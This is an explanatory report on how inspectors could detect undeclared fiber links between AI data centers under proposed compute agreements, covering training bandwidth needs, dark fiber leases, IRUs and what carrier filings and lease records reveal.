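# Verifying high-capacity fiber links between AI data centers

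## What is an undeclared link between AI sites?

An undeclared link between AI sites is a data connection between two data centers, or extra capacity on a known connection, that the operator did not report even though an agreement required it. No international agreement of this kind is in force. Researchers have drafted several, and most would limit or monitor computing power, because AI chips are expensive, come from very few factories and mostly sit in large buildings that use a lot of power. One weakness of a rule that counts chips building by building is that an operator can connect the buildings.

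Suppose an agreement allows each declared site (a data center whose location and computing capacity its operator has reported) at most 50,000 AI chips. A company owns two declared sites 40 miles apart, each with 50,000 chips. If the company runs enough optical fiber between them, it can train one model on 100,000 chips. Inspectors who count the chips at either site would find nothing wrong, because every chip is where the company said it was and the connection is the only violation.

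The usual way to train a model across two sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. After each batch, the chips at a site have computed a gradient, a list of small corrections, one for each parameter (adjustable number) in the model. The sites exchange gradients, average them, and apply the average to both copies, so they begin the next batch with identical models. The traffic is heavy because a gradient is about as large as the model itself (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024), and the basic method exchanges gradients at every step. Newer algorithms let each site take many steps between exchanges, which can reduce traffic by up to a factor of 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025).

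Companies already train single models across more than one data center. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, although neither company has published the distances between the sites. They explain that the largest runs need well over 100 megawatts, and that much power is easier to find in several places than in one. Most links between AI sites will therefore be innocent, and an inspector would need more evidence than the link itself to establish a violation.

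Distance matters too, because light takes longer to travel through a longer fiber. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) simulated data-parallel training of two GPT-3 models, with 13 and 175 billion parameters, on up to 8,192 chips split between two data centers 0.3 to 1,000 km apart. It concluded that the best separation is 10 to 100 km. The simulation used old models and a cluster far smaller than today's largest, so this range is a rough guide at best. If the range is about right, regional links are of most interest.

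### From one chip to another

When a chip in one building sends gradient data to a chip in another, the data leaves the first chip as an electrical signal and passes through the server's network card and several layers of switches toward the edge of the building. There a transceiver, a module small enough to hold in one hand, turns the signal into laser light. (Switches inside the building often use optical links too, with their own transceivers.) A long-distance transceiver sends light in one color, or wavelength, and each wavelength is a separate data channel. A passive optical device combines dozens of wavelengths onto one glass fiber. Traffic in the other direction normally has its own fiber, so engineers count fibers in pairs. Forty wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s each would give a single pair 16 Tbit/s in each direction.

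The pair shares a cable with other pairs. A cable may hold a dozen strands or several thousand, so the industry measures length in two ways. A route mile is a mile of cable path, and a fiber mile is a mile of one strand. If the cable in the example has 432 strands, its 40 route miles contain 17,280 fiber miles. A company that reports only one figure omits most of what an inspector would want to know about capacity.

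A cable owned by an outside carrier often ends in a data center's meet-me room, where carriers' cables connect to tenants' equipment. That room is a natural place to look for undeclared links, but a company that owns the whole building can bring in its own cable through another wall and connect it without a carrier.

Outdoors, the cable usually runs through conduit, buried pipe that several owners may share, although some cables hang from poles or lie directly in the soil. Whoever lays it needs a right of way, the legal permission to run a cable along or across land, and usually chooses the edge of a road, railway or power line. The glass absorbs a little of the light, so the signal needs strengthening after about 80 to 100 km, and long routes have amplifier huts, small powered buildings, at roughly that spacing. The 40-mile (64 km) route in the example could probably do without one. The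 light crosses it in about a third of a millisecond. At the far end, another transceiver turns the light back into an electrical signal, which passes through the second building's switches to the chip.

### Lit service, dark fiber and IRUs

The company that uses a fiber often does not own it, and the form of the contract determines what the owner knows.

With lit service, the customer buys capacity, say 400 Gbit/s between two addresses, and the carrier supplies and runs the optical equipment. The carrier therefore knows the endpoints and the capacity, and it can measure how much traffic passes, though encryption will normally hide the content.

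Dark fiber is installed optical fiber with no equipment sending light through it. The customer leases strands, attaches its own transceivers, and can later raise the capacity by changing the equipment at the ends. The fiber's owner knows which strands it leased out and where they go, but has little reason to know whether they carry one wavelength or forty. Kryś and colleagues cite analysis suggesting that the largest cloud companies could synchronize training over long distances using the large stock of dark fiber already in the United States.

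An indefeasible right of use, or IRU, is a long-term contract, commonly for about 20 years, that gives the customer exclusive use of particular fiber strands. For most practical purposes the customer controls those strands as an owner would, but another company's name stays on the cable and usually on the permits, so a search for cables owned by AI companies would miss strands held this way.

### Four ways to make the connection

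An operator who wants an undeclared link has four main options, and they leave very different evidence.

The operator can build a new route by trenching or stringing cable over the whole distance. This is slow and visible, and contractors, landowners and local authorities would all learn something about the work. The operator would have to give a reason for it other than linking the sites.

A party that wants an undeclared link can lease strands in an existing cable. Most of the route is then already in the ground, and may have been for decades. The only new work is splicing, installing equipment at the ends and possibly laying a short spur from each site to the nearest point on the cable. The fiber's owner knows about the lease but may not know that the fiber is for AI training.

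If the two sites already have a declared link, the operator can add undeclared capacity to it. Suppose the operator reported four wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s for backups and customer traffic, and later lights another thirty-six on the same fiber pair. Capacity would rise tenfold without any change to the cable, and the evidence would be mainly transceivers in two buildings that the operator controls.

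The last option is an indirect path through a third site or a carrier's shared network. Site A may have a declared link to an ordinary data center, which has a declared link to site B. Or both sites may buy large connections to the same carrier, whose network mixes their traffic with that of thousands of other customers. In either case, no single cable runs from A to B, and every segment may appear in somebody's records. Kryś and colleagues discuss a related evasion that they call compute structuring, in which a developer splits a training run into smaller workloads at different cloud providers. They think monitors might detect it from data volumes and the internet addresses that a group of chips communicates with, but expect this to be hard unless the providers share information.

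### Finding a link, measuring it and knowing its use

"Verifying the link" can mean several things. One is finding the link, which means establishing that a path exists between the two sites. Inspectors can do this using leases, permits, photographs or the sight of a cable coming through a wall, and a cable is hard to explain away once someone has seen it.

The number of fiber strands in an undeclared link sets an upper limit on its capacity. That limit is usually so high that it is weak evidence of intent, because cables tend to contain far more fiber than their users need at first. The transceivers give a better estimate of what the link can carry now, but operators can change that capacity in an afternoon if they have spare equipment.

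It is even harder to know how a link is used. Two sites may copy stored data over a very large link or train a model over a modest one. Kryś and colleagues mention INTELLECT-1, a model that volunteers on several continents trained over the internet, synchronizing only once every 38 minutes. They add that a developer could deliberately lengthen the interval to blur the traffic pattern. A graph of traffic over time would therefore be weak evidence of how a link is used.

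For this last task, researchers have proposed network taps, which copy the traffic on a link or record a fingerprint of it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would tap connections between servers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would tap every wire between a cluster and the outside world. They explicitly assume that physical monitoring of the site already guarantees that all traffic passes through their device, and they do not try to solve the problem of secret communication equipment. That assumption rules out undeclared fibers, so taps can show how links are used only after someone has established which links exist.

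### What existing proposals ask for

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in California that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) treats chips as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if someone has networked them to perform workloads together. A cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. The last two conditions apply at any distance, so two buildings joined by fiber can count as one cluster.

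The draft's networking conditions are mainly meant to stop people from linking small groups of chips into larger clusters. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the size of training run it prohibits, which implies that ten such groups linked with no loss of efficiency would need about ten weeks. The conditions do less to constrain large declared sites. Both sites in the two-site example are already far above the 16-chip line, and the draft sets no per-site cap that the combined cluster could exceed. It limits the size of the training run instead, and relies on inspectors and monitoring inside each facility to enforce that limit.

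The 25 Gbit/s threshold would also need to change before anyone used it for large sites. Scher and colleagues chose it because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers. But Cankaya and colleagues give 100 Gbit/s as typical for a single link at a data center's edge, so many ordinary business connections would exceed the threshold. The condition about working together avoids this problem, but an inspector has to know how a connection is actually used to apply it.

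Two other provisions of the draft are more relevant to links between sites. The first would have governments submit a register of their clusters, updated at least every 90 days, that includes the chips' "associated interconnects." That phrase could cover fiber to another site, though the article does not say so. The second would let the body that runs the agreement restrict bandwidth and latency between chips, or between chips and their data center's network.

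Scher and Thiergart sketch one such restriction, which would divide a data center into pods of 128 chips. Chips within a pod would communicate at full speed, around 400 Gbit/s, while the connection out of the pod would run at 1 Mbit/s. That is enough for the text going in and out of a trained model but far too little for gradients. Loading a large model at that speed would take about 75 days, so a physical switch would periodically open a fast connection, for instance once every 48 hours. Inspectors would check the switches and cabling through random visits and security cameras, without seeing any code or data. Scher and Thiergart rate the scheme as highly feasible within two years and describe their numbers as illustrative.

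If those limits held at both sites in the example, a secret fiber between them would carry almost no data, because each site's roughly 390 pods could together send out only about 390 Mbit/s. But the example allows each site to train models up to its own cap, which requires fast connections between pods. The limit would therefore have to apply to each building's outgoing data instead of each pod's. Scher and Thiergart mention a precedent, Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion to cap uploads from a data center to prevent theft of a model's weights, but they do not develop it into a rule about links between sites.

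Other proposals are vaguer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists data centers that exceed a "networking limit" among the violations to detect, which could refer to equipment inside a building as well as fiber leaving it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories. Five of the eight proposals include some restriction on bandwidth or latency, but none of the categories concerns links between sites. For sites already under monitoring, the paper defines success as no monitored facility violating the agreement. Two facilities could each meet that criterion and still exceed a per-site cap together.

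None of these proposals appears to set specific rules for fiber between two declared sites. It is harder to be sure that no government has such rules, because rules on data centers and telecommunications are scattered over many national agencies. The US Commerce Department came fairly close in the Federal Register (2024), where it proposed that owners of large computing clusters report to it every quarter. The law firm Steptoe, in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, quotes the definition of a cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" with a combined maximum above 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. "Transitively" means that if machine A connects to B and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster, which would help with indirect paths. Whether fiber between two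 cities counts as "data center networking" is open to argument. The 2023 executive order behind the proposal had set the threshold at 100 Gbit/s, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The order called for reports on the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster but did not mention connections between clusters, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

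## How much capacity makes a link matter?

The capacity thresholds in existing proposals range from 25 to 300 Gbit/s. Companies now build links for AI training that carry hundreds of times more than the highest threshold, and one published design calls for 20,000 times more. The capacity an evader would need depends on the model's size, how often the sites exchange gradients, and how much delay the operator will tolerate.

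### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025). Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, asked whether a company could spread a training run over many smaller sites if it could not get 10 gigawatts of power in one place. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data center beside each one, connected in a ring by 4,800 km of fiber. The sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips in total and train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 36 times as many as Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew.

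The calculation starts with the time between updates. The company would train on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 1.1 billion, because larger batches bring sharply diminishing returns. That makes about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the sites must complete one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows the exchange of gradients to add at most 5% to that time, or about a quarter of a second.

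Each of the 72 trillion numbers in the gradient takes 16 bits, so the whole gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). The sites pass pieces of it around the ring in both directions, adding their own numbers as they go, and each connection ends up carrying roughly one full gradient each way. Epoch AI gives neighboring sites 6 Pbit/s in each direction. Light takes 5 microseconds to cross a kilometer of fiber, so the synchronization time is:

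1.15 Pbit ÷ 6 Pbit/s + 4,800 km × 5 µs/km ≈ 190 ms + 24 ms ≈ 220 ms

With 64 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s each, one fiber pair carries 51.2 Tbit/s. Carrying 6,000 Tbit/s therefore takes about 117 pairs, which Epoch AI rounds to 120. Those 120 pairs contain 240 strands, which fit in a single 288-strand cable.

The network would cost about $410 million, less than half a percent of the $90 billion that Epoch AI gives for building the data centers without their chips. Laying the cable would cost about $53,000 per km and the cable itself $6,700 per km, for a total of about $290 million. Switches at the 23 sites would add $120 million.

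The estimate is probably too low. Epoch AI excludes amplifiers, which it expects to add only $500 to $1,000 per km, but even $100,000 per 100 km is very little for amplifying the signal on 240 strands. The published costs also omit transceivers, and the ring would need about 345,000. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, they would cost $1.7 billion, four times as much as everything else in the network. Even then the network would cost less than 3% as much as the data centers, so the price would not deter a company that had already built them.

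### An evader could manage with less

A company that wants to lose no more than 5% of its training time needs 6 Pbit/s. An operator evading a cap may tolerate more delay. If it accepts training that takes 50% longer, each exchange can last 2.4 seconds and 480 Tbit/s is enough, which requires ten fiber pairs instead of 120. With two sites of equal size, training would still be a third faster than on one site alone.

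The required capacity also shrinks in proportion to the model's size. A 2-trillion-parameter model, the size of Behemoth, has a gradient of 32 terabits. With the same 4.8-second batches and 5% limit, the sites training it would need about 170 Tbit/s, or four fiber pairs.

Both figures are for chips that sit idle during the exchange. Epoch AI calls this assumption pessimistic, because a site can start sending the gradient for the model's last layers while still computing the rest.

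Distance adds little time in this calculation, since light makes only one trip around the ring per update. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, by researchers at the fiber manufacturer Corning, found a much larger effect. In their simulation, training a 175-billion-parameter model on H100 chips took about 26 times as long with the sites 1,000 km apart as with the sites 0.3 km apart, and doubling the bandwidth hardly helped. The main reason seems to be that the simulated sites sent their gradients in many small messages, so the delay occurred many times in each update.

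Practical experience is closer to Epoch AI's view. Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. In what appears to be the same experiment, Nvidia reported more than 96% "training scalability," according to StorageReview's *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster*. The software combined results within each site before sending them over the long link. The figure is Nvidia's own, but it is a good reason not to dismiss a pair of sites because they are far apart.

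### One wavelength is already 32 times the lowest threshold

MIRI's draft agreement is at the other end of the scale, with a threshold of 25 Gbit/s. A single 800 Gbit/s wavelength carries 32 times as much, so an operator can exceed the threshold by lighting one wavelength on one fiber pair.

Even a fiber already in use can carry a link above the threshold. AT&T sent 1.6 Tbit/s, 64 times the 25 Gbit/s threshold, on one wavelength over 296 km of its network between Newark and Philadelphia, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AT&T sets 1.6 Tbps long distance speed record* (2025). Other wavelengths were carrying customers' traffic at the same time. An inspector counting cables, or even strands in use, would have got the same number before and after the test, so counting cables cannot enforce a threshold that low.

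### Links that companies say they have built

Microsoft's Fairwater network connects AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, with more sites to follow. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that sites in different states will train models together, and that the company designed the network for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. Epoch AI's figure of 72 trillion is smaller than that.

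Microsoft's announcements do not give the capacity of the route between Wisconsin and Atlanta. In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Scott Guthrie, who runs the company's cloud business, said that a building under construction near the Atlanta site would be on "that one petabit network." One Pbit/s would fill about 20 fiber pairs at Epoch AI's rate. But Guthrie was talking about neighboring buildings, and the route to Wisconsin may carry much less. For comparison, Microsoft has put the wide-area capacity of its entire cloud network at more than 4 Pbit/s, which is less than the capacity of one hop of Epoch AI's ring.

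The clearest figure for a single fiber pair comes from Internet2, a US networking organization for universities and research institutions. James Deaton, one of its vice presidents, writes that it connected two data centers 300 km apart at 57.6 Tbit/s, using all the available spectrum on one pair. This is slightly more capacity than Epoch AI assumed, over a longer distance than the average hop in its ring (about 210 km), so the estimate of 120 pairs looks realistic. Internet2 also plans to connect five sites over 3,400 km with a total of more than 138 Tbit/s, but this is the sum of the capacities of separate segments, not the capacity between any two sites.

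Deaton gives the link's capacity and length but does not name the company Internet2 built the network for or say where the data centers are.

WhiteFiber (2026), a company that rents out AI computing, reports 111.2 Tbit/s over 83 km of dark fiber, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, using only part of the spectrum. This is nearly twice Internet2's figure, but the two are hard to compare because WhiteFiber does not say how many fiber pairs it used or whether it added the two directions together. Either a second pair or a sum of both directions could explain the difference.

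The companies involved also describe the link differently. WhiteFiber calls it an R&D test ahead of a commercial launch, while DriveNets (2026), which supplied the network equipment, calls it the industry's first commercial deployment. WhiteFiber's description is safer, since it owns the clusters and was still planning further tests. DriveNets adds that the companies compared two racks of chips at one site with one rack at each site. This is useful evidence about the connection, but it is a much smaller test than training a large model across both clusters.

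All of these figures come from organizations describing their own work or products, but they are enough to establish that tens of terabits per second between two sites is ordinary engineering in 2026.

### What 120,000 fiber miles means

Microsoft says it has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the Fairwater network. This sounds like enough cable to circle the Earth almost five times, but the figure counts fiber miles. In a cable with 864 strands, a standard size for a large cable, every route mile contains 864 fiber miles:

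120,000 fiber miles ÷ 864 strands ≈ 139 route miles

In a single trench, that would cover only about a fifth of the roughly 670-mile straight line from Atlanta to Milwaukee. If Microsoft had instead spread the fiber evenly along one 700-mile route, the route would have about 170 strands. In 12-strand cables, the same total would cover 10,000 route miles. Any of these networks would fit the announcement, but they would differ greatly in capacity and in how much construction there would be to find.

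Fiber described as "new" may also have been in the ground for years. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes "over 120,000 new fiber miles" delivered in the past year, but the company's other article explains that it built some of the network's cables and repurposed others it had acquired years ago. Presumably "new" means new to this network. Microsoft does not say how much of the fiber was already in the ground, and a search for recent digging would miss that part.

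### Training with less communication

Training methods that exchange gradients less often can work over lower-capacity links, so an inspector would need to find smaller links. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a method in which each site sends its model updates a fragment at a time while training continues. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across two data centers, with one second of computing per step, ordinary data parallelism needed 113 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. The new method needed 1.9 Gbit/s, or about 0.5 Gbit/s when the sites rounded their updates to 4 bits per number.

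Google DeepMind (2026) also reports doing this outside simulation, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, well below even the 25 Gbit/s threshold. Ordinary data parallelism across the same sites ran more than ten times slower. Google notes that this comparison is somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would arrange more bandwidth in advance.

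It is less clear how well these methods work for the largest models. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model with connections between machines limited to 1 Gbit/s, but the run lasted only 4,000 steps and used a small collection of Wikipedia text. Kryś and colleagues cite research that found such methods become more effective as models grow. If Google's 60-fold saving held for Epoch AI's model, 6 Pbit/s would fall to about 100 Tbit/s, or two fiber pairs. This estimate is speculative because Epoch AI's model is 6,000 times larger than the one Google trained across the four regions. Still, an agreement designed around 120-pair links could become outdated while it was being negotiated.

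### Small, medium and large links

Three link sizes cover most of this range. The last two columns give the time to send one full gradient at 16 bits per parameter, excluding the light's travel time.

| Link | Capacity | Fiber strands | Wavelengths | 2-trillion-parameter model | 72-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 800 Gbit/s | 2 | 1 | 40 seconds | 24 minutes |
| Medium | 57.6 Tbit/s | 2 | 72 | 0.6 seconds | 20 seconds |
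| Large | 6 Pbit/s | 240 | 7,500 | 5 milliseconds | 0.2 seconds |

A small link consists of two strands of optical fiber and a transceiver at each end, plugged into equipment that the data center probably already has. It is far too slow for sites that exchange gradients every few seconds. But if the sites trained the 2-trillion-parameter model for 100 steps of 4.8 seconds between exchanges, a 40-second transfer would slow training by only about 8%.

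A medium link uses the same two strands as a small one, but the operator needs 72 transceivers and the optics to combine their light, perhaps a rack or two of equipment at each site. This is enough to train the 2-trillion-parameter model in the ordinary way, with an exchange at every step and a slowdown of about 12%. Someone who dug up the cable could not tell by looking whether the link was medium or small.

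A large link takes up most of a 288-strand cable, which is roughly 2 cm thick. Each end needs 7,500 transceivers and about 120 large switches. This equipment might fill a few dozen racks, compared with around 1,530 racks of chips at the smallest site in Epoch AI's scenario. Enough strands may be harder to find than rack space. Many older long-distance cables have fewer than 240 strands, so an operator wanting a large link would probably have to lay a new cable or lease fiber in several existing ones.

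## What do carrier filings, route maps and lease records show?

When an operator leases fiber strands for a link, the company that owns the cable has a record of the lease. Many cable owners also file reports with telecom regulators and supply route maps to commercial databases. An inspector would want to know how much capacity a carrier has sold between two named data centers. No regular public filing in the United States, the European Union or China appears to show this. Carriers' own lease records come much closer, but outsiders can rarely get them.

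### What regulators collect

| Filing | Who files | What it contains | How often | Public? | Capacity between two named sites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband Data Collection (US) | Internet access providers | Where they offer service, and at what speeds | Twice a year | Mostly | No |
| Form 499-A (US) | Companies that sell telecommunications | Revenue by type of service | Yearly | Filers' names and contact details | No |
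| Special access collection (US) | Sellers and large buyers of dedicated lines | Bandwidth by address, bills by circuit, some route maps | Once, for 2013 | No | Partly |
| Infrastructure register (EU) | Public network operators, utilities, public bodies | Routes and uses of ducts and poles | Kept up to date | To network operators on request | No |
| Broadband survey (EU) | Operators, through national authorities | Broadband coverage | At least every three years | Mostly | No |
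| Data center energy report (EU) | Data centers of 500 kW or more | Energy use, total bandwidth in and out | Yearly | Only as combined totals | No |
| Annual license report (China) | Licensed telecom businesses | Business results, network construction | Yearly | Partly | Apparently not |

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, runs the Broadband Data Collection to help governments direct money to places with poor internet service. It publishes the resulting "location-specific broadband availability data" (FCC, 2026) on a national map, where anyone can look up an address and see which companies offer internet access there. The map does not show private links between data centers because they are not offered to the public.

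Recent changes do not fill the gap. Rules the FCC adopted in May 2026 require providers to report the availability of "broadband internet access service" instead of "broadband connections" on a related form, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted Report and Order and FNPRM* (2026). If anything, the new wording makes the form less relevant to private links.

### The closest the FCC has come

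The FCC once collected much of the information an inspector would need, to study competition in special access, the industry's name for dedicated lines between two or more fixed points. Responses were mandatory, and the FCC expected 4,000 of them, taking an average of 134 hours each. The data described 2013, and the last filings were due in February 2015.

The FCC's *Instructions for Data Collection for Special Access Proceeding* (2014) required competing carriers to list the business and government addresses they connected in areas where federal price caps applied to the incumbent phone company. For each address, a carrier reported the total bandwidth it had sold and the bandwidth it used itself. If it held fiber strands under an indefeasible right of use (IRU), it also named the main supplier.

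If a carrier had sold 400 Gbit/s between the two sites 40 miles apart in the earlier example, its list would have shown about 400,000 Mbit/s at each address, but neither row would have identified the other end of the line. In a building with many tenants, a single row would have combined all their bandwidth. FCC staff might have matched the two ends using the carrier's billing data, which covered individual circuits and named the customers.

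Dark fiber would have been harder to spot. The collection covered it because a connection only had to be capable of carrying a dedicated service, according to the FCC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Special Access Data Collection* (2014). But the instructions required carriers to enter zero for bandwidth at any address where they had sold no such service. If a customer leased strands and ran 50 Tbit/s over them, the address would probably have been listed with zero bandwidth.

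The FCC also asked competing carriers for maps of their fiber. Each line on a map came with the carrier's legal name, trading name and FCC registration number, plus a record number, but there was no field for strands, capacity or tenants. Carriers had to draw the fiber they held under IRUs as well as the fiber they owned, so five carriers with strands in one cable could have produced five lines. They could leave out long-haul connections between their service territories, which might have included a route like the one between Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. The FCC did not ask incumbent phone companies for maps.

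Few people outside the government could see even this much. The FCC's *Order and Modified Data Collection Protective Order* (2015) limited the most sensitive data to outside lawyers and consultants who had no part in their clients' competitive decisions. Fifty people applied for access. The FCC then received eight objections on behalf of roughly 140 companies and rejected almost all of the objections. Approved reviewers worked in a secure online system where they could not print, email or download the data, and they saw codes instead of customers' names.

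After other federal agencies raised concerns about the security of communications networks, the FCC further reduced the detail in the data. Reviewers would see which carriers had fiber in a census block, the smallest area the US census uses, but not the route through it. For any connection sold above 1 Gbit/s, they would see only that it exceeded that speed, so they could not have told a 2 Gbit/s office connection from a 57.6 Tbit/s training link.

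An inspector could not have gained access as a reviewer, because reviewers had to promise to use the data only in the FCC's special access proceeding. Still, the collection is good evidence that a government can make thousands of carriers hand over detailed network records. The FCC collected them to decide how to regulate prices, a much less pressing purpose than enforcing an agreement on AI.

### Europe and China

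The EU's Gigabit Infrastructure Act, most of which has applied since November 2025, lets network operators request the location, route and current use of existing physical infrastructure. This includes ducts, poles and manholes but excludes cables, including dark fiber, so an operator could find out exactly where a duct runs without learning which cables are inside it. EU countries also survey broadband coverage, but these surveys have the same limitation as the American map.

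Under EU energy-efficiency rules, data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must also file annual reports that include total bandwidth into and out of the site. A link of tens of terabits per second could stand out in that total if the operator counted private fiber. Even then, the figure would not show where the link goes, and the European Commission publishes only combined totals for many data centers.

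In China, telecom companies report each year on their business and network construction to the authority that licensed them. Part of the report is public, but the public part does not appear to include circuits between named customers. The carriers' own records may be more useful. In 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told data center and internet access companies not to build their own transmission facilities, so a Chinese cloud company normally has to lease long-distance lines from one of a few state-owned carriers. Those carriers' records should therefore cover most of the country's long-distance links. Foreign inspectors would need the government's help to see the records, which is a serious weakness if the government wants to hide a link.

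### Networks that cloud companies own

In the United States and the EU, a cloud company that lays its own cable and carries only its own traffic has few of these reporting duties. It offers no internet access to the public, so it has nothing to report in the Broadband Data Collection. Companies that provide telecommunications only to themselves do not have to file Form 499-A. The European register covers public networks and utilities, so it would include the duct holding a private cable only if the duct belonged to an operator that has to report.

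The special access collection could have covered some private networks. The FCC warned companies that connected their own facilities with private fiber that they "may still be required to file," and the field for bandwidth a carrier used itself would have captured some of that traffic. But the FCC exempted business customers that provide an "information service" from the questions for buyers, and many internet companies could have claimed that exemption. It is therefore unclear how a large cloud company should have responded.

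Leasing dark fiber does not create a public filing either. Junde Liu, a law graduate who writes about AI infrastructure, explains the law in Compute Law Blog's *Dark fiber and long-term fiber agreements for AI data centers*. In 2008 the FCC withdrew orders that would have made the large regional phone companies publish their rates for dark fiber. It had too little evidence that they offered the fiber to all customers on equal terms, which is part of the test for a common carrier. The FCC left open whether dark fiber could count as a common carrier service. Most owners avoid that status by supplying only the fiber and leaving the customer to light it.

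The last few meters of a link are also outside the federal system. A cross connect is the cable that joins a tenant's equipment to a carrier's inside a data center. The data center operator's service agreement covers it, according to Compute Law Blog's *Fiber and network connection agreements for AI data centers*. The operator knows the cable exists but has no duty to tell a telecom regulator.

### Commercial route databases

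Companies such as FiberLocator and GeoTel sell access to maps of fiber routes, mostly to businesses that want to know which carriers can serve a building. Much of the data comes from route files that carriers supply because a listing brings in sales. The map companies can fill gaps with published network maps and public records. Academic researchers used similar material to make InterTubes, a map of long-distance cables in the United States.

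A typical record is a line on a map with the name of the company that offers service along it. It may also give the type of route, the buildings already connected and, less often, the number of fiber strands in the cable. These records generally do not show who leases the strands, how many are lit or what equipment lights them. Carriers have little reason to share these details, since a buyer can ask for a quote and a competitor could use them to poach customers.

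The company named on a route map may not own the cable. A carrier that holds an indefeasible right of use (IRU) on another company's cable can advertise the route as part of its own network, so a map may show two lines for one cable, as on the FCC's maps. Counting lines would then overstate the number of separate routes between two sites.

Cables that are not for sale are a bigger problem. A cloud company that builds a cable for itself gains nothing by listing it and may prefer to keep the route secret. The absence of a line between sites A and B in a database is therefore very weak evidence that no cable connects them.

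Route databases would be most useful to an inspector who already had legal power to see carriers' records. If six companies list fiber near both data centers, the inspector could start with those six. The inspector would also need to ask electric utilities, railroads and cities, which often own fiber they do not advertise.

### What a dark fiber lease leaves behind

Suppose the company that owns sites A and B wants 24 fiber strands (12 pairs) in an existing cable that passes near both. The cable's owner first checks its inventory for 24 free strands along the whole route and reserves them. The parties have usually signed a confidentiality agreement by this point, because the route and price are sensitive.

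An IRU contract normally names the strands, describes the route and sets out the test the fiber must pass. It also covers fees, maintenance and the customer's right to resell or transfer the capacity. The customer often pays half the upfront fee when it signs and half when the fiber passes its test, so the date of the second payment shows roughly when the link became usable.

Technicians then splice the strands into a continuous path. A route often uses several lengths of cable, and strand 37 in one may join strand 112 in the next, so the owner keeps splice records that list every join. In this example, the records would show the path of all 24 strands from one site to the other.

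For the acceptance test, a technician sends pulses of light down each strand and times the reflections, which give the strand's length and the loss of light at each splice. The measured length for a 64 km route should be slightly more than 64 km because crews leave spare loops of cable. An inspector could use the results to check whether the fiber was long enough to reach the site named in the contract. After the test, the owner hands over the strands, and the customer connects its own equipment.

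| Record | What it would show | Can an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|
| IRU or lease | Parties, strands, route, price | Rarely |
| Securities filing | A large deal, sometimes the contract itself | Yes |
| Financing statement | A claim on the owner's fiber | Yes, usually by searching for the owner's name |
| State utility approval | A utility's lease of its fiber | Often, with parts blacked out |
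| Property tax records | Value of the owner's network | Usually totals only |
| Splice records | The path of each strand | No |
| Test results | Length and condition of each strand | No |
| Invoices | Customer, fees, payment dates | No |
| Cross-connect order | Which tenant connects to which carrier | No |

The public records in this list are less helpful than they sound. For example, a financing statement is a notice that someone has a claim on another company's property. Compute Law Blog recommends that IRU customers have one filed in case the fiber's owner goes bankrupt. State offices index these notices by the property owner's name, which here would be the fiber owner's, so a search for the AI company's name could miss the notice.

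Whether a fiber lease needs state approval depends on who owns the fiber and where it is. In California, investor-owned electric utilities need the state utility commission's permission to lease fiber to others. A cloud company could avoid this process by leasing from a telecom carrier instead.

One dark fiber IRU, between the American telecom companies McLeodUSA and Norlight, did become public through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Compute Law Blog uses it as an example of a typical IRU. According to the blog, it identifies the specific strands, describes the route, and sets terms for testing, fees, maintenance and resale. An inspector with an equivalent document for sites A and B would have found the link.

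A large AI company is unlikely to have to publish a fiber lease in its SEC filings. The SEC generally requires a company to publish a contract only if it is material, meaning important to investors, and outside the ordinary course of business. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $131 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures Compute Law Blog takes from the *New York Times*. A $50 million fiber lease would be about 0.15% of the four companies' average spending that quarter. Even when a company has to publish a contract, it can black out commercially sensitive details.

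The seller may be more eager than the buyer to publicize a deal. Lumen, a large US carrier, has announced $8.5 billion in AI-related fiber deals with customers including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. An inspector can use such an announcement to decide whose records to request, but a dollar total does not identify a route between two sites.

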